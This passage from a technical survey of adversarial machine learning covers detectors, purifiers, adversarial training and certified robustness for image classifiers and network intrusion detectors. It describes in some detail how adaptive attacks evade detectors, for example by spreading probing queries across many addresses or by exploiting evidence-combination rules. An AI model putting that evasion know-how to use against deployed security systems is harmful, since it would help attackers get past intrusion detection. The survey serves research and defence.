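Five of the ten detectors made the classifier no more robust, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple data. On MNIST, changes of nearly 4 start to become noticeable. On CIFAR-10, the changes were invisible for all the detectors. The third attacker did almost as well as the second. An attack using a model trained on a different half of the data beat the extra-class detector 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than it needed against an undefended network.

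The dropout detector was the hardest to evade. It randomly switches off parts of the network, repeats the prediction many times and rejects inputs whose predictions vary too much. The first adaptive attack failed because its objective varied so much in size that the search could not balance the objective's parts, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the average loss over several fixed versions of the randomised network and succeeded 98% of the time.

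Feature squeezing was not among the ten, but Warren He and colleagues soon adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack to it. When Xu and colleagues ran this attack on their MNIST detector, it succeeded 68% of the time with no limit on pixel changes, and 1% of the time after they clipped each pixel's change to 0.3. The 1% figure understates the risk, because an attack that searches within the limit should do better than one whose examples are clipped afterwards. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) showed that stronger attack settings alone could get past the detector with little visible distortion.

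### From a detector to a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification, even though a detector does not have to recover the right label.

The proof starts with a classifier and a detector that together are robust on an input x at distance ε. This means that they accept x and label it correctly, and either reject or correctly label every other input within ε of x.

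Suppose an attacker changes x into x̂, at most ε/2 away. A new classifier can then use the system as follows:

1. If the system accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If the system rejects x̂, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return that input's label.

The search always finds an accepted input, because the system accepts x, and x is within ε/2 of x̂. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore, by the triangle inequality, within ε of x. The system correctly labels every accepted input in that range, so the new classifier correctly labels x̂ and any other input within ε/2 of x.

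In an example with a single feature, an attack is at x = 5 and ε = 2. The system labels inputs from 4.5 to 5.5 "attack" and rejects everything else between 3 and 7. If an attacker moves the input to 6, the system rejects it. The new classifier searches from 5 to 7, finds accepted inputs only between 5 and 5.5, and correctly returns "attack".

The new classifier is impractical, since step 2 may require an intractable search through the inputs of a deep network, but it needs no extra training data. Conversely, a defender can turn a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. This detector also requires a slow search, and its clean accuracy may fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.

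### What follows for claims of strong detection

The theorem lets us compare a detector with the best known classifier at half the distance. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. Miller and colleagues claimed that their detector had a robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 for L2 changes of up to 2.9. That implies a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best classifier at the time reached 30%. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied classifiers far better than any known at the time, though none of the papers mentioned this. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks.

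Some of the comparisons required converting a detector's error rates into robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 detector misclassified 5% of clean images, rejected up to 20% of them and missed up to 19% of attacks. These errors add up to at most 44%, so its robust accuracy would be at least 56% at distance 4. The best classifier reached 10% at distance 2. The detector's designers had tested it with an adaptive attack, but the attack was probably too weak.

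None of this proves that such detectors are impossible. The theorem gives reason to doubt them only if we also assume that a slow search at prediction time can't greatly improve robustness by itself. Tramèr gives evidence that robustness is limited by a lack of data rather than computing power, but leaves the question open.

The theorem also allows detectors to cover twice the distance that classifiers can. Certified defences match this closely. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector reached 37% at an L∞ distance of 8/255, and a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255.

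This advantage is smaller if the system has to tolerate small, harmless changes. Tramèr's definition allows it to reject an input after the slightest change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) considers systems that must not reject inputs changed by less than αε. It proves that such a system can be built from a classifier robust at distance max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}, for any δ between 0 and 1. That distance is ε/2, as before, when α = 0 and δ = 0.5, but rises to 0.6ε when α = 0.2 and δ = 0.4.

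The proof also requires a distance that is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr notes that the usual measure of an adversarial patch, a sticker-like change to one area of an image, does not qualify. Some changes to network traffic don't either. If an attacker can pad a flow but not shrink it, a detector only has to be robust to padding. The search in step 2 could find a smaller flow that no attacker could produce from the original, and where the detector's robustness is not guaranteed. A good detector of padded flows would therefore not necessarily imply a good classifier.

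### Recent purifiers and detectors

Diffusion purifiers are hard to attack properly because the attacker has to compute gradients through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory, and because each run uses fresh noise. DiffPure's original tests used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and gave a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). But *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that PGD combined with EOT, which averages gradients over random draws, was more effective than AutoAttack against such purifiers. *ADBM* (2024) then ran PGD with EOT using gradients through the entire process, recomputing intermediate results to save memory. Under this attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 45.83%, while its clean accuracy was 90.49%.

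Even the remaining robustness may have little to do with removing perturbations. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who also knew the random draws, and concluded that these purifiers rely on randomness to evade attacks and cannot really remove perturbations. Relying on draws the attacker doesn't know is closer to parameter protection than to purification, although a defender can keep the draws secret by making new ones for each input.

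A full attack takes a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes one on a diffusion purifier that ran for two days on two A100 data-centre processors. It started from 64 images that the system classified correctly, and accuracy on them averaged 28.1% over the later steps. A first attempt with poor gradients had left accuracy at 69%. Designers face the same computational demands when they test their own purifiers. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) used 200 PGD steps with 20 random draws each on CIFAR-10, or 4,000 gradient computations per image. *NADD* (2026) used only 512 test images because of the computation required, which leaves a margin of error of about ±4 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%.

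TARO, the purifier by Wesego and Rooshenas, combines several noise levels. The diffusion model makes a coarse estimate u_c of the clean image from a very noisy copy and a fine estimate u_f from a less noisy one. The system then moves the image towards

u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

and repeats the process. If a pixel is 0.5 in the coarse estimate and 0.6 in the fine one, γ = 1.5 gives a target of 0.65. The coarse estimate contains less of the perturbation, and the fine one restores detail. Wesego and Rooshenas report better robust accuracy than earlier purifiers under adaptive L∞ attacks, but found L2 attacks harder to resist. They also warn that attacks which skip the repeated adjustments when computing gradients can severely overstate the robustness of such methods. Smooth, low-frequency changes are another weakness of standard diffusion purifiers, as a separate attack called DiffBreak showed.

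Simpler purifiers perform badly when the attacker knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that view web pages as images. On 60 web-shop pages, an adaptive attack cut robust accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise. The attacker used BPDA to approximate gradients through the compression, and averaged over random draws of the noise. The sample is small, but the drops are much larger than the margins of error.

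Designers of new detectors now often test them against adaptive attacks, though the attacks vary in quality. *USAD* (2026) compares a batch of inputs with a batch of clean ones, and its test gives the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector. The attacker maximises the classification loss minus the detection statistic, with no weight to balance the two. If the loss can grow by 20 while the statistic can change by only 1, the search will mostly increase the loss and do little to evade the detector. A similar scaling problem made the first attack on the dropout detector fail. *GeoDetect* (2026), a detector for models that link images with text, is better tested. One of its adaptive attacks has an adjustable weight, and a second is designed to balance the two goals.

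Other detectors look for series of similar queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tested one on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against OARS, an adaptive attack on this kind of detector. OARS still produced adversarial examples, but only by adding substantial noise. The paper argues that any other adaptive attack would need similarly large changes, but a test against one attack is weak evidence for that. Like other defences against probing, the detector also does little against an attacker who creates adversarial examples on a substitute model.

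## Detectors for network traffic and tabular data

Any grid of brightness values is a valid image, so image detectors have to look for statistical oddities. Detectors for tables and flow records can use a simpler signal, which is whether a record breaks a domain constraint. No real event could have produced such a record, so the system can reject it without knowing anything about the attack. Some of the statistical signals used for images also work on these data. It is less clear whether any of these signals would catch an attacker who sends real packets, because most experiments alter feature vectors and assume that the attacker does not know about the detector.

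### Rejecting impossible records

In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley's group learned the rules for a constraint check from data, using an algorithm by Leslie Valiant. The algorithm starts with every rule that a chosen format can express and deletes any that a training record breaks. Suppose the data contains SSH flows over TCP, NTP flows over UDP, and DNS flows over both. The DNS flows eliminate any rule that ties DNS to one protocol. The rules against SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP remain because no record breaks them.

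The algorithm needs no examples of invalid records, but like the group's earlier method, it forbids legitimate combinations that are missing from the training data. At its strictest setting, it accepts only exact copies of training records. The group chose the most permissive setting to give the attacker as much freedom as possible. A detector using that setting would raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

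The group tested the rules on 11 features of NSL-KDD and on phishing data with 10 features. The rules caught up to 82% of the altered records. A solver tried to repair each invalid record by changing a limited share of its features, and the group counted every record the solver could not repair as correctly classified. Part of the 34% gain in accuracy described earlier therefore comes from detection. The solver often failed to repair records altered by PGD, probably because PGD changes many features at once.

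The check does nothing against altered records that obey the rules, as most of CaFA's did.

A NIDS computes its flow records from packets, so the arithmetic in those records is always consistent. The record in the earlier example, whose mean packet size did not match its total, can exist only if someone edits it after the software has produced it. An outside attacker can't do that, so a check for this mismatch would never raise an alarm in service. Rules that real packets can break, such as those on combinations of TCP flags, are more useful. So are checks on tables that the attacker fills in directly, such as a loan application in which the monthly income doesn't match the annual one.

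If the altered flows in an experiment are impossible, other detectors can score well just by flagging impossible flows, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would work on real traffic.

### Comparing the prediction with the data

MANDA, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, uses two statistical signals to detect adversarial examples aimed at network intrusion detection systems (NIDS). According to *NetDiffuser* (2026), one module flags inputs for which the NIDS's prediction is inconsistent with the data manifold, the region of feature space that real records occupy. The other flags inputs close to the decision boundary.

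Suppose an attacker pads a password-guessing flow until the NIDS labels it "benign", but eight of the ten most similar training flows are attacks. The manifold module checks for this kind of conflict between the predicted label and the labels of similar training data. The boundary module relies on many attacks stopping as soon as the label changes, which leaves the flow near the decision boundary. In the earlier linear example, the disguised flow scored −0.1, so a slight change would turn it back into an "attack", whereas a typical benign flow might score −2.

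Neither signal depends on pixels, so both make sense for traffic, but they work best when the attacker makes a small change. A network attacker can make a large one that moves the flow well past the boundary and in among benign flows. Some unaltered flows also lie near the boundary because they are ambiguous, and the second module would flag those too.

*NetDiffuser* uses diffusion models to generate adversarial traffic and tests it against MANDA and a detector adapted from images. The image detector, from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, feeds the kernel density and dropout uncertainty described earlier into a logistic regression. It relies on adversarial examples lying off the data manifold. A generator trained on real traffic can produce examples that lie on or near the manifold, so such attacks test these detectors better than FGSM does.

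### Several detectors for one classifier

Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues (2022), in *TAD*, trained detectors on adversarial examples, as Metzen and colleagues had done for images. They used transfer learning, which reuses a network trained for one task as the starting point for another. Each detector starts with copied layers from the intrusion classifier and adds new layers on top. All of these layers are then trained to tell altered flows from unaltered ones. On FGSM examples from NSL-KDD, these detectors were about 97% accurate. When the copied layers stayed fixed, as in the image version, accuracy was 84–86%. Retraining the classifier's own layers instead of a copy worked almost as well but made the classifier worse at finding intrusions.

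In their first design, the detectors took input from successive layers of a single classifier. Their outputs were mostly the same, so combining them helped little. The second design follows Kitsune, an intrusion detector that splits the features into groups. This design used up to nine groups for NSL-KDD and five for CIC-IDS2017, each with its own classifier and adversarial detector. The outputs of these detectors differed much more, because an attack may change the features in one group but not another.

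That makes the rule for combining them important. Suppose one of five detectors gives a probability of 0.99 that a flow is altered, and the other four give 0.4. A majority vote accepts the flow, and the average is only 0.52. The Dempster-Shafer rule treats each detector as a separate piece of evidence. If each detector gives only a probability, the rule multiplies their odds. The combined odds are 99 × (0.4/0.6)⁴ ≈ 19.6, or a probability of 95%.

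The table gives results for the second design with the Dempster-Shafer rule. Debicha and colleagues call the measure a detection rate, but it must be accuracy on test sets in which half of the flows are altered, because a detector that labels every flow as unaltered gets 50%.

| Dataset | Attacks used in training | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | FGSM only | 99.9% | 95.4% | 51.0% | 86.8% |
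| NSL-KDD | Carlini-Wagner only | 61.4% | 54.3% | 93.1% | 80.0% |
| NSL-KDD | All four | 98.2% | 99.8% | 88.9% | 99.7% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | FGSM only | 100.0% | 100.0% | 51.1% | 69.4% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Carlini-Wagner only | 99.4% | 95.9% | 96.4% | 89.1% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | All four | 99.9% | 99.8% | 88.4% | 91.7% |

Detectors trained only on FGSM do no better than chance against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Trained detectors had the same weakness on images, and it matters because a defender can't know which attack to expect.

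Debicha and colleagues also tried flagging any flow on which an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one disagree. Averaged over all combinations of training and test attacks, this method was less accurate than TAD, at 71.7% against 81.9% on NSL-KDD and 74.1% against 88.7% on CIC-IDS2017. But after training on FGSM alone on CIC-IDS2017, it reached 70.6% on Carlini-Wagner examples, compared with TAD's 51.1%, so part of TAD's average lead comes from tests on attacks it was trained on.

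The attacker in these tests knew everything about the intrusion classifier but nothing about the detectors. Debicha and colleagues think this is plausible because defenders have not settled on a standard defence. An attacker who knew about the detectors could exploit the Dempster-Shafer rule by making just one group of features look extremely normal. If one of the four undecided detectors in the example gave a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.4, the combined probability would fall from 95% to about 3%.

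It's also doubtful whether the altered flows were possible, and Debicha and colleagues acknowledge that they may not resemble realistic traffic. The attacks edited feature vectors, leaving protocol, service and flags unchanged and limiting each perturbation to 10%. These limits don't keep totals, counts and means consistent, so the detectors may partly have learned to recognise impossible flows.

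### Features the attacker can't change

Debicha (2023), in *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks*, takes more care over validity. His thesis includes an attack on botnet detectors, which look for traffic from networks of hijacked computers. When the attack changes one feature, it also updates the features that depend on it. The attacker prepares the altered flows on separate models and relies on them to evade the defender's model too. The experiments use CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and CTU-13, a collection of botnet traffic.

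The defence divides the features by whether an attacker can modify them and combines the outputs of several small neural networks. A disguised botnet flow may have benign-looking packet sizes and durations while the features the attacker cannot modify still indicate a botnet. A network that reads only those unmodifiable features gives the same output before and after the disguise, so the attacker can change the combined output only through the other networks.

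Modifiable features carry much of the information about ordinary attacks, so the simplest version of this idea, which discards them all, would lose that information. Debicha and colleagues cite work by Apruzzese and colleagues in which removing these features caused more false alarms. Fusion keeps the information but leaves the attacker some influence. How much depends on the weight given to each network, so an adaptive attack should target the fused output. The thesis concludes that adversarial detection is an efficient defence but makes the system more complex.

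### Voting, retraining and watching for queries

In *Tiki-Taka* (2020), Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras combined three defences against attackers who learn by probing the detector. They later published fuller results in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*. They trained three types of neural network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and attacked them with five black-box methods that used only the system's label for each flow, benign or malicious. The attacks evaded the undefended detectors up to 35.7% of the time.

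The attacks could change 22 features, mostly to do with timing, by up to 20% each. Zhang and colleagues rejected altered records that broke simple rules, such as a mean plus one standard deviation exceeding the maximum. Their test was stricter than most, but it still allowed impossible flows, because the attacks could change the recorded gaps between packets but not the recorded number of packets per second. In a one-way flow of ten packets over 2 seconds, lengthening every gap by 20% stretches the flow to 2.4 seconds and lowers the rate from 5 packets per second to about 4.2. The altered record would still list the rate as 5, which is impossible with the longer gaps.

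The first defence is a vote that accepts a flow as benign only if all three networks agree. With the vote in place, the five attacks succeeded between 8% and 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues reran the attacks on the voting system itself, so this test is at least partly adaptive. The vote had little effect on accuracy for unaltered traffic, which was 98.7%.

The second defence, ensemble adversarial training, retrains the networks on adversarial examples made with FGSM and two iterative variants. After retraining, adversarial attacks still succeeded about 13% of the time on average when the detector names the type of attack, and about 17% when it only separates benign from malicious. Zhang and colleagues write that average success "drops to" 6.70% and 5.78% respectively, but their charts show that these figures are the reductions in percentage points. In the benign-or-malicious setting,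 81.5% of the adversarial examples that had fooled the original voting system also fooled the retrained one. We estimate from the voting system's precision and recall that retraining also raised its false positive rate from about 0.7% to 1.1%, assuming the test data has the same share of attacks as the full dataset.

The third defence detects the repeated queries of a black-box attack. Successive queries are usually very similar, so the system stores up to 500 recent flows from each internet address and measures how close each new flow is to them. A neural network trained to place similar flows close together reduces each flow to three numbers. The system then averages the distance from the new flow to its 200 nearest neighbours from the same address, and blocks the address if the average is below a threshold.

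Adding this to the retrained networks stopped one of the five attacks completely and cut the success rate of the others to about 6–7%. Most of the remaining successes took only one query and came from "Infiltration" flows that the networks had misclassified even before they were altered. This was partly because Zhang and colleagues had removed a timing feature that identifies these flows, and restoring it raised their detection to over 97%. The remaining 6–7% therefore reflects weaknesses in the underlying detector more than the effect of adversarial changes.

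The system can't raise an alarm before about the 201st query, because it needs 200 earlier flows for comparison. That is early for HopSkipJumpAttack, which took about 35,000 queries in one run. But an attacker with a botnet could divide those queries among 176 addresses and send fewer than 200 from each. An attacker with one address could mix in unrelated flows. Zhang and colleagues anticipated this, so they store 500 flows rather than 200. To keep fewer than 200 similar flows among any 500, the attacker would need about 88,000 flows for 35,000 queries, which would slow the attack but not prevent it.

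The query detector raised no false alarms on traffic streams simulated from the training data. Real addresses are harder for it to handle, because many people may share one address and some devices send nearly identical messages all day. No test used an attack designed to evade the detector.

### Purifying a flow record

A purifier for traffic would replace a suspicious record with a more typical one before classification. The replacement doesn't have to be a valid flow, because nobody sends it over the network. But adding noise is less natural for flow records than for images, because a small amount can turn a packet count of 3 into 3.2, which isn't a whole number, and a category such as TCP can't change slightly.

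It's also unclear which way the purifier should move the record. Suppose attack flows typically have a mean packet size of 400 bytes and benign flows 450, and an attacker pads an attack flow to 430. A purifier that moves the record towards the nearest typical value takes it to 450, which makes the attack look even more benign. It can recover the original only if other features still identify the flow as an attack. With images, the small perturbation budget usually keeps the altered input closest to its original class, but this can't be assumed for traffic. Attacks like *NetDiffuser* also aim to produce records realistic enough that a purifier would leave them unchanged.

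A defender can also purify the packets themselves, for instance by removing unnecessary padding before the software computes any features. This reverses added padding exactly, but it does not remove extra packets or delays.

### Why most alarms are false

In TAD's tests, half of all flows were adversarial. Adversarial flows would be rare in ordinary traffic, so false alarms would far outnumber correct ones, as in the earlier example with 100 adversarial inputs in a million.

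Even a detector with a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 95% would raise 9,999 false alarms and 95 correct ones on such traffic, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. On a test set in which half of the flows are adversarial, 99% of its alarms would be correct.

For half of the alarms in ordinary traffic to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one flow in 10,500. The published results are far from showing a rate this low. TAD reached 96.2% accuracy on an NSL-KDD test set that mixed all four attacks, after training on all of them. Its false positive and false negative rates therefore add up to about 7.6%, and the false positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 7.6%.

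Combining evidence from several flows can help. Suppose the 100 adversarial flows come from ten addresses that send ten flows each, and the system raises an alarm only if it flags at least three of an address's ten flows. It would catch all ten attackers almost every time. If errors were independent, only about 11 of the 99,990 innocent addresses would cause an alarm, so nearly half of the alarms would be correct. But errors are not independent, because a computer with unusual software tends to produce the same unusual flow repeatedly. The attacker can also spread the flows across more addresses, as with query detection.

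A system can tolerate more false positives if each flag leads to a second check that uses few resources, as in the design by Yuan and colleagues. If the system instead blocks the connection or calls an analyst for each flag, 9,999 false alarms are probably enough to make the operator switch the detector off.

### When the NIDS is itself an outlier detector

An outlier-based NIDS already rejects unusual flows, so the adversarial examples that evade it are those it classifies as normal. An adversarial detector that also looks for unusual flows will therefore catch few of them. *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) notes that adversarial examples can greatly weaken even complex outlier-based NIDSs.

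Suppose the NIDS uses an autoencoder and raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds 0.5. An attacker pads and delays packets until the error is 0.48. A second detector that measures the same error with a threshold of 0.45 would catch this flow, but it would also flag every harmless flow between 0.45 and 0.5. The defender could get the same result by lowering the first threshold to 0.45.

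A second detector can add more when it accompanies a supervised classifier. The classifier may label a flow "benign" even though it lies far from all real traffic, and an outlier test can catch that. MANDA's comparison also suits a classifier better, because it checks a predicted class against the data. TAD's results don't settle whether a second detector helps an outlier detector, because Debicha and colleagues replaced the autoencoders in Kitsune, an outlier detector, with supervised classifiers.

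A second detector is useful here only if it measures something that the first does not. Query detection does this by comparing flows from the same address, which can be suspiciously similar even when each one looks normal. A second detector could also use features that the NIDS does not use, such as the contents of unencrypted packets. The attacker would then have to make the traffic look normal on both sets of features while keeping the attack working.

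## Adversarial training and certified robustness

Adversarial training, the main form of robustness optimisation, has held up better on images than any other defence that lacks a proof of robustness. Certified methods prove that no permitted change to an input can alter a prediction. Both approaches lower accuracy on unaltered inputs, take a lot of computation, and protect only against the changes the defender planned for.

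### Minimising the worst-case loss

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead minimise the average loss after the worst permitted change to each input:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

E is the average over the data and S is the set of permitted perturbations, for example every δ with an L∞ norm of at most ε. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation trains the model against that attack.

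The two kinds of training can select different models. The earlier linear detector had weights (2, −1, 0.5), and its retrained version had (2, −0.5, 0.5). The worst change within a budget of 0.2 moves the score by 0.7 in the first model and 0.6 in the second. The table gives the logistic loss on the two flows from that example.

| Flow | First model, unaltered | Retrained model, unaltered | First model, worst case | Retrained model, worst case |
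|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack (0.5, 0.6, 0.4) | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Benign (0.2, 0.7, 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 1.14 |
| Total | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.72 | 1.69 |

Ordinary training would select the first model because it classifies both unaltered flows correctly. Min-max training would select the second because it detects the attack however it is disguised, even though it raises a false alarm on the benign flow.

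### The PGD training loop

The inner problem has an exact solution for a linear model but not for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with PGD. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255 and ε = 8, each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and shift every pixel by a random amount of at most 8.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each image, and move every pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
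3. Bring any pixel that is now more than 8 from its original value back to that limit. This is the projection.
4. After seven rounds of steps 2 and 3, compute the loss on the altered images with their correct labels, and update the weights to reduce it.

A pixel that was originally 100 might start at 103, then move to 105, 107 and 109. The projection brings it back to 108, where it stays if the gradient keeps pointing upwards.

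Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights at the altered images. For a smooth loss, the gradient at the worst δ gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks are not smooth enough for the theorem to apply exactly, and PGD finds the worst δ only approximately. Mądry and colleagues therefore tested how much PGD's result depends on where it starts, running it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. It ended at many different perturbations with very similar losses, which suggests, but does not prove, that a gradient attack that does much better is hard to find.

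The resulting network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training, and a robust accuracy of 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Some small networks could learn the ordinary task but gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD, because a boundary that stays away from every training image is more complicated and needs a larger network.

The attack accounts for most of the computation in training, since each PGD step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

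### Training against a weak attack

Replacing PGD with FGSM would remove most of this computation, but the model can then learn to defeat FGSM without becoming robust. Suppose the loss rises from 0.1 at the original image to 3 halfway along FGSM's single step, then falls to 0.2 at the end. FGSM training uses only the loss at the end, so it has little to correct, but a PGD attack stops halfway and fools the model.

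Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with FGSM at large perturbation budgets fitted the narrow range of examples it produces and had no robustness against PGD. At small budgets the loss is closer to linear, and FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD.

Adding random noise before the single step helps at small perturbation budgets but not at large ones. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares this method, N-FGSM, with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. With a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 22.68% for N-FGSM and 23.78% for PGD. At 32/255, it fell to 0.00% for N-FGSM and 4.13% for PGD.

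A weak attack is just as misleading in testing. Mądry and colleagues point to earlier work that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.7, for pixels between 0 and 1. An attacker with ε above 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could reach 70% accuracy against that attack.

To make results comparable, the public leaderboard RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, which combines improved versions of PGD with a black-box search. Four of the defences on its CIFAR-10 list have a robust accuracy below 2%.

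### TRADES

PGD training uses only altered images in its loss, so it has no separate setting for how much clean accuracy matters. TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced, adds one. The method starts from an exact division of the error:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted change to cross it. TRADES gives each its own term:

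min_θ E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_{δ ∈ S} L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ].

Here f(x) stands for the model's class probabilities. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs, and the second penalises any difference between the predictions before and after the attack. The penalty does not use the label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

In practice, the penalty is usually a KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes it as Σ p′ᵢ ln(p′ᵢ/pᵢ), where p holds the probabilities for x and p′ those for x + δ. If an attack changes the probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is 0.31. With 1/λ = 1 it adds 0.31 to the loss, and with 1/λ = 6 it adds 1.87. The ordinary loss is 0.11 if the first class is correct, so with the larger weight, reducing the total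 loss mostly means keeping the prediction stable.

The training loop barely changes. The inner steps maximise the divergence instead of the loss. They start from a slightly noisy copy of x because the divergence has zero gradient at x.

Zhang and colleagues varied 1/λ for a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10, and measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
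|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The first increase in 1/λ raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4, while the second raised robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 5. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the same range, probably because the task is easier.

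Raising the perturbation budget used in training eventually adds little robustness while reducing clean accuracy. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), using a budget of 10/255 in the later stages of training for one method on CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy only from 50.72% to 50.91% and cut clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57%.

### Why clean accuracy falls

One possible explanation is that the classes lie too close together. Zhang and colleagues construct an example with a single feature between 0 and 1, where the true class alternates in bands of width ε. A perfect classifier makes no natural errors, but its robust error is 100% because a change of ε can move any input into a neighbouring band. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% natural error and 50% robust error. The example is mathematically sound, but it stretches the definition of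 an adversarial example because the altered input actually belongs to the other class. The result therefore reflects a poor choice of perturbation budget as much as a limit of classifiers.

Tsipras and colleagues argued in an earlier theoretical example that robustness can also reduce clean accuracy because some useful features are easy to disturb. Suppose one feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. A hundred others each average 0.3 for one class and −0.3 for the other, with random variation around that average (standard deviation 1). The mean of the hundred identifies the class 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.6 can reverse all hundred averages, while the first feature keeps its sign. A robust classifier has to rely on the first feature, so its clean accuracy drops to 95%. The attacker does not change the true class, and more data would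 not prevent the drop.

The remaining explanation for the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is a shortage of data and model capacity, which RobustBench results directly support. In 2020, one team trained the same large architecture with and without extra images. The extra images raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. Both could not have risen this much if the trade-off came only from the task itself.

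These explanations are compatible, and some clean accuracy is lost even in models with plenty of data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the models on RobustBench with undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.59 points lower on average. The gap was similar, at 7.92 points, in the 41 of 96 comparisons that used exactly the same architecture. On CIFAR-100 the average gap was 17.47 points, or 13.96 for the ten exact matches.

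### Progress on CIFAR-10

The table shows how results on CIFAR-10 have improved for an L∞ budget of 8/255, according to RobustBench's list in April 2026.

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Extra training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% | None |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | None |
| 2019 | Unlabelled data | 89.69% | 59.53% | Real images |
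| 2020 | Larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% | Real images |
| 2023 | Better image generator | 93.25% | 70.69% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | More efficient sizes, more computation | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic |

Most of the progress since TRADES has come from more training data. The best model without extra or synthetic images reaches 58.09%, only five points above TRADES. More data helps partly because a model that rarely trains on the same image twice has less chance of robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls as training continues, even while it rises on the training images. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) describes robust overfitting as a dominant phenomenon in adversarial training.

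Bartoldson and colleagues built the leading model. They trained hundreds of networks to work out how robustness depends on model size and on the number and quality of synthetic images, then used the resulting formulas to choose efficient settings. Although CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, training the model still took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, at least a fortieth of their estimate for a language model with 7 billion parameters.

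No model from 2025 or 2026 appears on the April list, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same leader in June. MeanSparse, a modification of the leader, scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%. But an attack that uses BPDA to get around MeanSparse's added operation lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, so it ranks second on the leaderboard. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy is 42.66%, with a clean accuracy of 75.22%.

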